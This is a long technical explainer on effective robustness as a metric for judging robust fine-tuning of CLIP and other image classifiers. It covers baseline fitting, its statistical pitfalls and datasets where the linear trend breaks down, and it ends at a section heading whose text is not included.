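# Effective robustness as a metric for judging robust fine-tuning methods

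## What effective robustness measures and why fine-tuning needs it

Effective robustness is the difference between a machine-learning model's accuracy on data that differ from its training data and the accuracy expected there from an ordinary model that does equally well on familiar data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the score in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers later used it to test whether a large pretrained model stays robust after further training for a particular task.

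Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For a model trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet's own test images is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. (These images are technically the validation set, but researchers in this field use "test set" and "validation set" interchangeably.) Accuracy on a test set with the same classes but images gathered differently is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the difference between the two kinds of data is called a distribution shift.

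### CLIP, from pretraining to fine-tuning

The usual test case is CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Pretraining is the long first phase of training on broad data, before training for a particular task. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and training adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs have similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not.

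A model pretrained this way can classify ImageNet pictures "zero-shot", meaning without training on any of them. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and runs the captions through the text encoder. The model predicts the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with the picture's vector.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) writes the same procedure as an ordinary classifier. If g(x) is the image vector and the caption vectors form the columns of a matrix W, the class scores are g(x)ᵀW, so W serves as the last layer of a network. Further training on labelled images can start from this classifier. Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Standard fine-tuning, or end-to-end fine-tuning, trains the last layer and the encoder together, with no step to protect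 robustness.

### The five usual shifts

Wortsman and colleagues measured OOD accuracy on five test sets, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still follows their set-up with the same five:

- ImageNetV2 is a replication of the ImageNet test set, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new Flickr images by the original procedure.
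- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery) of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected mainly from Flickr.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's. *ObjectNet* puts the drop in performance at 40 to 45%, relative to other benchmarks.
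- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), consists of 7,500 natural images in 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50, a widely used network, had misclassified.

Taori and colleagues call these shifts natural, unlike synthetic shifts, which researchers create by adding noise or blur to existing images. The distinction matters because they found that robustness to synthetic shifts does little to predict robustness to natural ones.

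### What fine-tuning does to accuracy

Wortsman and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for one of the larger CLIP models (ViT-L/14@336px):

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
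| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Standard fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowers average accuracy across the five distribution shifts by 4.8 points. Linear probing gains nearly as much on ImageNet and loses only 0.8 points on average across the shifts. Both kinds of training improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, the shift most like ImageNet, but reduce it on the other four. The drop on ImageNet-A is more than 12 points under standard fine-tuning.

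How much a model loses also depends on training details that can't be inferred from its ImageNet accuracy. Two papers from 2026 report that standard fine-tuning raises the ImageNet accuracy of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, from about 68.3% to 81.3%. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists the fine-tuned model at 71.3% on ImageNet-R, a figure taken from an earlier paper, while *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists it at 65.6%. On ImageNet-A, the two figures are 44.5% and 36.6%. The zero-shot figures agree to within 0.1 points, so the disagreement must come from the fine-tuning or from how each group evaluated the result. Training settings are a plausible cause. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and got ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points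 apart but OOD accuracies as much as 8 points apart.

### Why raw OOD accuracy misleads

It would seem natural to judge a fine-tuning method by its OOD accuracy and stop there. The trouble is that OOD accuracy also rises when a model simply gets better at ImageNet. Recht and colleagues ran a large collection of classifiers, spanning about a decade of research, on both the original test set and ImageNetV2. Every one did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking hardly changed and the results lay close to a straight line:

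accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2

On this line, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy comes with about 1.1 more points on ImageNetV2, even when nothing was done to make the model robust. Higher OOD accuracy may therefore mean that the model is a better classifier in general, that the shift affects it less, or both.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its standard accuracy was ten points higher. Its accuracy fell 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first model, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

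Comparing drops alone can mislead, partly because the drop depends on ID accuracy too. In the data of Recht and colleagues, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, falls from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 12.5 points, and that of the best model of 2018 falls from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop of 10.7. Both models sit near the same line, so the smaller drop is about what we would expect from the higher ID accuracy. A drop can also shrink because a model has got worse. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. The gap between its accuracy on ordinary images and on ImageNet-R was 43.5 points, against 56.0 for a normally trained ResNet-50. Yet its accuracy on ImageNet-R was lower, 31.4% against 36.1%, and the gap was smaller only because its accuracy on ordinary images was lower by even more.

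### Effective and relative robustness

The remedy of Taori and colleagues is to compare a model with what its ID accuracy predicts. They write β(x) for the baseline, the OOD accuracy to expect from a model whose ID accuracy is x. They fit β to the results of a testbed, a collection of models that in their case included 78 standard ImageNet classifiers with no robustness measures. The effective robustness of a model f is then

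ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

in percentage points. An ordinary model lies on the baseline and has ρ = 0. A model above the baseline has positive effective robustness.

If the two imaginary models faced the ImageNetV2 shift, β would be the line given above for it. At 80% the line predicts 68.6%, so the first model has ρ = 75 − 68.6 = 6.4. At 90% it predicts 79.7%, so the second model has ρ = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7. The second model is one point more accurate under the shift, but its effective robustness is about ten points lower.

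The same calculation shows that standard fine-tuning reduced effective robustness even on ImageNetV2, the one shift on which it seemed to help. Zero-shot CLIP has 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 64.8% on ImageNetV2. The model reaches 70.5%, so ρ is 5.7. Fine-tuning raises its ImageNet accuracy to 86.2%, for which the line predicts 75.5%. The model reaches 76.8%, so ρ falls to 1.3. The second prediction is rough because 86.2% is slightly above the ImageNet accuracy of the best model on which Recht and colleagues based their line. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by 6.3 points, but an ordinary model with the same improvement on ImageNet would have gained 10.7, so CLIP lost most of its advantage over ordinary classifiers even though its raw accuracy rose.

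In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured pretrained models after every epoch of fine-tuning. They found that effective robustness fell gradually even while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising, so anyone tracking only the two accuracies would have missed the loss. They also describe models with ρ above 1 point as exceedingly rare, which suggests that a loss of four points is large.

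A high ρ is still no guarantee of a good model. Andreassen and colleagues stress that a model can lie well above the baseline and have low OOD accuracy all the same, because its ID accuracy is low as well. An intervention, meaning any change someone makes in the hope of more robustness, could therefore raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, and nobody would want it. For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second quantity, relative robustness. If f′ is the model with the intervention and f the same model without it, then

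τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

They say a useful intervention should have both ρ and τ above zero, which rules out some real cases. On a test of whether predictions hold steady across near-identical video frames, their adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but τ averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models among them. Those networks did better on the shifted data than their ID accuracy predicted, but worse than they would have without adversarial training. Requiring only a positive τ would not be enough either, because a change that merely moves a model up the baseline, such as a better architecture, raises OOD accuracy but leaves ρ at zero.

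### What "in-distribution" means for a model trained on the web

ImageNet is literally ID for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but not for zero-shot CLIP, which never used it as a training set. Wortsman and colleagues therefore avoid the terms ID and OOD. They use "reference distribution" for the data that fine-tuning targets and "shifted distribution" for the rest. Fine-tuning on ImageNet does make it training data, but the resulting model still depends heavily on the web images used in pretraining. Most papers keep the older labels anyway. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and calls ImageNet ID and the shifted sets OOD, so "ID" in practice means the dataset used for fine-tuning.

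The term "out-of-distribution" is just as loose. ImageNet's creators told annotators to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings, so a cartoon of a lighthouse is out of distribution for an ImageNet classifier. It may not be for a model trained on web images, which include many cartoons. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could help on ImageNet-R, but they declined to count this in favour of pretraining generally, because Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) extends the doubt to all web-scale models, for which the usual OOD sets may be less of a shift than they are for standard classifiers. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy of 89.0% on ImageNet-R and 76.6% on ImageNet is consistent with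 that suspicion, although ImageNet-R is also easier because it has 200 classes instead of 1,000. A positive ρ for CLIP may mean that it generalises unusually well, or that its training data already contained pictures much like those in the test.

### Choices behind a score

The value of ρ thus depends on choices unrelated to the fine-tuning method. The evaluator must first choose a testbed, because its models set the baseline. Standard ImageNet classifiers are the usual choice, but they share neither CLIP's pretraining nor its fine-tuning.

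The result also depends on which shift is used, or which shifts are averaged. Morelli and colleagues average four test sets, leaving out ObjectNet, and get 59.5% for zero-shot ViT-B/16. *The Geometry of Robustness* averages OOD accuracy over only ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R and reports 62.6% for the same model, although the two papers agree almost exactly on each individual test set.

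The ID test set must be chosen just as carefully. When a shifted set has only 200 classes, Taori and colleagues compute ID accuracy on those same classes. A ResNet-50 is right about 76% of the time on all of ImageNet, but 92% of the time on the 200 classes that ImageNet-R uses. When models have different pretraining data, one must also decide which model's data distribution the ID set should represent. Shi and colleagues found that replacing an ImageNet test set with one built from another model's training data can reverse which group of models appears more robust.

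Finally, τ depends on the reference model. Taori and colleagues defined τ relative to the same model without the intervention, but a robust fine-tuning method, one designed to raise ID accuracy without losing OOD accuracy, can be compared with either the standard fine-tuned model or the zero-shot model. In the table above, linear probing has an average τ of +4.0 points relative to standard fine-tuning and −0.8 relative to the zero-shot model.

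## Fitting the baseline and checking that it holds

An error in the baseline β affects every score computed from it. Taori and colleagues obtain β by rescaling the accuracies of ordinary models and fitting a straight line to them, and later papers reuse the procedure with small changes. The procedure produces a line even when the points have no linear trend, so anyone who uses it must also check that the trend is linear.

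### Building the line

The first step is to gather a testbed of models. Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet models but fit the line to just the 78 "standard" ones, which were trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and not designed for robustness. The other models used extra training data or a robustness intervention, so they scored those against the line and left them out of the fit.

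The standard models should span a wide range of accuracy. The architectures in this testbed run from AlexNet, at 56.5% on ImageNet, to networks above 80%, and they include ResNet-50s trained on as little as 1/32 of the images. Training on less data is a convenient way to get weak models, and it seems safe because Taori and colleagues found in a separate experiment that it lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A narrow range makes the slope of the line uncertain. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of transformer image classifiers, fits a line to 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%. It treats the result only as a sensitivity check, because the models are too few and too close in accuracy to determine the line reliably.

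The two test sets must also cover the same classes. For ObjectNet, both accuracies use only images from the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. The testbed's two video-frame test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, use 30 and 24 broad categories, each covering several ImageNet classes. Any model scored later needs an ID accuracy measured on the same classes as the models used to fit the baseline.

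The third step is to change the scale. Plain percentages suit a straight line badly because accuracy cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, 1.11x − 20.2, predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore write each accuracy x as a fraction and convert it to the logit scale:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

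The logit scale stretches the ends of the range. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20 on this scale, while going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, which matches the intuition that the last errors are the hardest to remove. The scale was chosen mainly because it gave the best linear fits. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit scale instead. The probit of x is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability x. Either scale makes the trend much straighter than plain percentages do.

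The fit itself is an ordinary regression. If model i has ID accuracy xᵢ and OOD accuracy yᵢ, least squares finds the slope w and the intercept b that minimise

Σ (logit(yᵢ) − w·logit(xᵢ) − b)²

over the standard models. To get back to accuracies one applies the inverse of the logit, expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the baseline is

β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b)

The baseline is a straight line on the logit scale and a gentle curve that stays between 0 and 100 on the percentage scale. Although the fit uses logits, ρ is still in percentage points.

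The last step is to show the uncertainty, which has two sources. The first is the finite number of test images. Taori and colleagues give each point a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct answers under the exact binomial distribution. Miller and colleagues use 95% intervals. At 70% accuracy, the 99.5% interval extends about 1.3 points to either side on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, and almost 4 points on the 1,109 images of ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

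The other source of uncertainty is the fitted line, which Taori and colleagues assess with a bootstrap. They resample the standard models at random with replacement, refit the line, and repeat this 1,000 times, then use the refitted lines to form a 95% band around the original. The band indicates how much the line depends on which models of the same general kind happened to be in the testbed, but not how much the line would change if the testbed included a different kind of model.

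### A worked example

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.7, which are invented but not unusual values. For a model with 75% ID accuracy, logit(0.75) is 1.10, and subtracting 0.7 gives 0.40. Since expit(0.40) is 0.598, the baseline predicts 59.8% accuracy on the shifted data. For 85% ID accuracy, the same steps give 1.73, then 1.03, then 73.8%. A model with 85% ID accuracy and 76% OOD accuracy therefore has ρ = 76 − 73.8 = +2.2.

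With a slope of 1, an intercept of −0.7 means that the shift multiplies every ordinary model's odds of a correct answer by e^(−0.7), or about one half. A model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 1.5 to 1 under the shift.

Whether an effective robustness of +2.2 points is distinguishable from chance depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 shifted images, the 95% interval around 76% accuracy extends less than one point to either side. With 1,109 images, it extends about 2.5 points, so the model could easily lie on the baseline.

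The size of ρ also depends on the model's ID accuracy. Our model is 0.12 above the line in logits. That distance would be 2.8 percentage points for a model with 75% ID accuracy but only 1.0 for one with 95%, so ρ shrinks as models approach perfect accuracy even if their advantage in logits stays the same. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* avoids this by leaving the distances in probit units, but these are harder to interpret.

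Dividing OOD accuracy by ID accuracy is a poor substitute for fitting a baseline, because the ratio can differ between models that lie exactly on the baseline. In the example, it is 0.80 for an ordinary model at 75% ID accuracy and 0.87 for one at 85%, so the second would wrongly rank as more robust. The choice of measure can even reverse a conclusion. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* mainly uses the ratio, which rises with later training checkpoints (a correlation of +0.978). When robustness is measured from a fitted line instead, the correlation is negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models are used to fit the line. The later checkpoints improved on shifted data, but by less than their gains in ID accuracy predicted. The testbed is narrow, so the exact values are not very reliable, but the correlation was negative in every usable fit.

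### How well the line fits

The usual summary of a fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy (on the transformed scale) that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point is on the line. Taori and colleagues report values for their standard models of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. They suggest that the YTBB-Robust value is lower because its categories correspond poorly to ImageNet's, and perhaps because the video test sets are small. They found the same broad pattern on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

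An R² that rounds to 1.00 still leaves some scatter around the fitted line. On ImageNetV2, a wide version of ResNet-101 has an effective robustness (ρ) of −0.87 points and one variant of ResNet-50 has +0.98, and Taori and colleagues class both as standard models. A half-point gain in effective robustness from fine-tuning is smaller than the 1.85-point difference between these two models.

R² also depends on how widely OOD accuracy varies across the testbed, so it is a poor guide to the size of the scatter. Suppose models typically miss the line by 2 percentage points. If their OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the same scatter gives an R² of about 0.56. The typical miss in percentage points is more useful for judging a particular ρ.

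Miller and colleagues tested how general the trend is, using more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of data. Their results include CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, and some tasks closer to practical use:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² (probit scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
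| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

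The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation or optimiser moved it along the line, as did stopping training early or training on anything from 1% to 80% of the data. R² was 0.99 in each of these experiments. iWildCam is the exception in the table. Its pretrained models follow a different line from those trained from scratch, which happens on some datasets but not others. For the models trained from scratch, the line accounts for only about half of the variation.

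### Why ordinary models fall on a line

The regularity is surprising because older theory gives little reason to expect it. Classical results bound the difference between a model's in-distribution and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the two data distributions. The accuracies must be nearly equal if that distance is small, but OOD accuracy could be almost anything if it is large. Neither case predicts the tight line well below the diagonal that experiments produce.

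Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which such a line does appear. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with its centre at yμ and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift moves the centre to yμ′ and changes the standard deviation to σ′, where

μ′ = aμ + cΔ and σ′ = γσ

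Here a, c and γ are positive constants and Δ is a random direction of length 1. (Miller and colleagues write α and β for a and c, but β already stands for the baseline.) A linear classifier has a vector of weights θ and predicts the sign of θᵀx. On the original data its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so probit(acc_ID) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖). The same calculation for the shifted data gives

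probit(acc_OOD) = (a/γ) · probit(acc_ID) + (c/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope a/γ, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how well the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero. The paper's theorem shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the term's absolute value is at most (c/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d), which vanishes as d grows.

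In a simulation with a = 0.7, γ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions, the points followed the predicted line. On this line, 85% ID accuracy corresponds to 76.6% OOD accuracy, and 95% corresponds to 87.5%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The proof needs θ to be independent of Δ, so training can't use any information about the shift. Training on ID data alone meets this condition. Pretraining on broader data might not, and a pretrained model could then lie above the line. The mathematical model is also far simpler than ImageNet. It has only two classes, and its line has no intercept, whereas fitted lines generally have one.

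Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from real models and make no assumption about the shape of the data. The first part of their argument is that classifiers resemble each other, in that a stronger model correctly classifies nearly every image that a weaker one does, plus some more. They measure this with the dominance probability, which is how often the weaker of two models is right about an image and the stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

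If this ordering were perfect, the images that at least one of three increasingly accurate models classifies correctly would fall into three groups: those all three get right, those only the two better models get right, and those only the best model gets right. The shares of images in the second and third groups are the differences in accuracy between neighbouring models. If the shift changes both shares by about the same factor, differences in OOD accuracy are roughly proportional to differences in ID accuracy, and the three points lie close to a line.

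The second condition is therefore that the shift does not change the layers too unevenly. Mania and Sra found that, from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, any mixed pattern of right and wrong answers among three models became at most 31% rarer or 38% more common, with an additional allowance of less than one percentage point.

Neither ordered models nor a mild shift is enough by itself to keep models close to a line. In one of their constructed examples, three perfectly ordered models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, but the shift is drastic, and the OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model is 20 points off the line through the other two. In another example, the ID accuracies are the same and the shift is as mild as ImageNetV2, but the models make their mistakes independently, and the middle model is 16.3 points off the line. If the models had been ordered, it could have been off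 by at most 5.5 points.

This argument explains why a line exists better than it explains why models fall so close to it. For perfectly ordered models with accuracies from 21% to 83%, the range that Mania and Sra studied, their general bound allows a deviation from the line of about 11 points on ImageNetV2, while real standard models deviate by about one. The argument does clarify what a high ρ requires. For a model to sit far above the line, either it must correctly classify images that standard models of similar or higher accuracy get wrong, or the shift must favour the particular images it is good at.

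### Shifts without a usable line

Both explanations depend on conditions that some datasets don't meet. The clearest case is Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from breast-cancer patients, where the task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training set, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging every model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) only reduced it. A line through the middle of these results would give some ordinary models a ρ of +20 and others −20.

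Artificial noise can have a similar effect. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, equally strong in every direction, R² fell to 0.44. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Their mathematical model suggests that uniform noise therefore changes the shape of the data as well as its spread, and that classifiers relying on different directions lose different amounts of accuracy. To test this, they used noise with the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across directions, and R² rose to 0.93. This is one of the few cases in the field where researchers predicted when the trend would return and then tested the prediction.

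Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, sorted a wider range of image corruptions by spatial frequency. Changes in brightness or contrast are low-frequency, since they affect large areas smoothly, while noise on individual pixels is high-frequency. They pruned three network architectures, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and fitted a line to each architecture. The linear trend did not hold for pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. Even for low-frequency corruptions, the architectures sometimes lay on separate lines, in which case one architecture would appear more robust against a shared baseline than against its own line. A linear baseline is safer for the natural replications of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the shift from CIFAR-10 to its replication CIFAR-10.1 is mainly low-frequency.

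ImageNet-A is a more awkward case for research on fine-tuning because it is one of the five usual shifts. It contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues show that this selection puts a sharp bend in the plot. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. One straight line cannot describe both parts, so they fit a separate line on each side of the ResNet-50.

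Even when the fit accounts for the bend, ρ is sensitive to small errors in ID accuracy where the slope is steep. ID accuracy here comes from the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A uses, or about 10,000 test images. For a model at 95%, the sampling error is about 0.4 points, which a slope of 8 multiplies to more than 3 points in the predicted OOD accuracy. A difference of two or three points in ρ on ImageNet-A is therefore weak evidence, even after averaging it with results from four better-behaved shifts.

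### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

On some data, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, making 1,000 models. Within almost every network, varying the number of epochs produced this pattern, but faintly, because the models covered a narrow range. The pattern became obvious when they trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

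They then showed how easily a study could miss this. When they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of models with nearly the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies. The differences between networks had hidden the trend within each one. They also compared ordinary training methods across epochs and seeds on five other datasets, and found inverse correlations to some extent in four.

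Backgrounds give a simple example of the cause. If cows mostly stand on grass in the training data and mostly on sand in the shifted data, a model that relies more on grass gains ID accuracy and loses OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies rarely found such cases because they compared many architectures at the end of training, and different architectures often learn much the same thing. Miller and colleagues did follow networks through training on CIFAR-10.2 and found them on the line at every epoch. Their result still stands, but a clean trend on one dataset is weak evidence that another dataset will show one.

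Noisy labels are another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. The digits were coloured, and colour gave a partly reliable hint that was weaker in the OOD data. They flipped some of the labels at random and trained the network until it fit every training label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but when many were, one rose as the other fell.

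They repeated the experiment with more than 400 fine-tuned models on satellite images whose labels were correlated with geographic region. The correlation was positive without label noise, but negative when the noise rate was 0.5 and the models fitted the training set perfectly. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks kept the models from memorising every noisy label, the correlation stayed positive but was weaker.

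They argue that wrong labels cannot be learned from the features relevant to the class, so a model that memorises them has to use irrelevant "nuisance" features. These do little harm on ID data, but a shift that moves many of them at once can push an input across the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, under some conditions on its weights and on the direction of the shift, they prove that a correctly classified input becomes misclassified with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features in use. In their simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, since at a fixed noise rate a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

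A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and fine-tuning can stop before the model memorises every training label. But the satellite models were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, so the effect is not confined to toy networks. If the baseline slopes downwards, a positive ρ means that the model lost less OOD accuracy than other models lost as they improved on the ID test set, which few readers would recognise as robustness.

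### What a high R² can hide

A falling trend can have a high R², because R² measures how close the points are to a line and ignores the line's direction. R² is also very sensitive to outliers. If nine models form a round cloud with no trend, and a tenth is ten standard deviations below their average on both axes, R² for all ten is 0.83. The fitted line essentially joins the cloud to the outlier and gives no information about differences within the cloud, which may contain all the models of interest.

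In real evaluations, a few outlying models can produce a high R². *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares methods of predicting OOD accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models. In one case, a few models with accuracies below 40% raised the R² between predictions and true accuracies to 0.912, but the rank correlation, which measures only whether the two put the models in the same order, was 0.475. In another, R² was 0.881 and the rank correlation was −0.911, so the models with the highest predicted scores tended to have the lowest accuracy. In a third, R² was only 0.475 and the rank correlation was 0.793, because the relationship was a curve. These R² values compare prediction scores with OOD accuracy rather than ID with OOD accuracy, but outliers affect both comparisons in the same way.

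Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for ID and OOD accuracy in *Data Curation Matters*. They trained models on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on other parts of the United States. Some models used the original table, and others used a language model's numerical encoding of each row. Many in the second group collapsed to predicting the same answer for everybody. The accuracy of such a model is the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so these models all fall on the same point in the plot. When the test data came from Puerto Rico, 61.6% of the configurations in one set of models collapsed. R² for that set was much higher than for the models that used the original table, even though the models that had not collapsed were nowhere near forming a line. Worse, the collapsed models appeared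 to be among the best, because most people in the Puerto Rican data earned less than $50,000.

A scatter plot shows all of these problems, and a rank correlation reported with R² shows several of them. Refitting the line without the weakest models also helps. If the slope changes much, the prediction for a strong model depends on networks that have little in common with it. Fine-tuned CLIP models have high ID accuracy, so a baseline for judging them has to fit the strongest standard models more closely than models around AlexNet's accuracy.

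### When to leave the score out

The most useful check is to compare the OOD accuracies of standard models whose ID accuracy is close to that of the model being scored. If these accuracies differ by as much as the effect one wants to report, ρ cannot separate that effect from ordinary variation. The differences are a point or two on ImageNetV2, so a gain of five points is meaningful, but they are as large as 45 points on Camelyon17, where no plausible gain would be meaningful.

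The score should also be left out if the trend is flat or falling, if it depends on a handful of points, or if no standard models are near the ID accuracy in question. Pooling can hide a falling trend, as it did for Teney and colleagues, so plotting a few single training runs epoch by epoch is also useful. A bend in the trend is less serious if its cause is known, as on ImageNet-A, and each side has enough models for its own fit. If no baseline is reliable, ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and relative robustness τ can still be reported, because none of them needs a fitted line.

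## Scoring fine-tuned models against the usual baseline

The testbed that Taori and colleagues scored in 2020 included networks pretrained on extra data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Studies in 2021 examined how fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's score and found that it removed much or all of the model's effective robustness. Later that year, a method called WiSE-FT recovered part of the lost robustness.

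The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, contains an early example. OpenAI's researchers fitted a logistic regression to the outputs of CLIP's frozen image encoder on the ImageNet training set, a form of linear probing. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about three years of progress for the field, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. An ordinary model with that much more ImageNet accuracy would have done much better on the shifted data, so CLIP lost almost all of its advantage in ρ.

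### The score during fine-tuning

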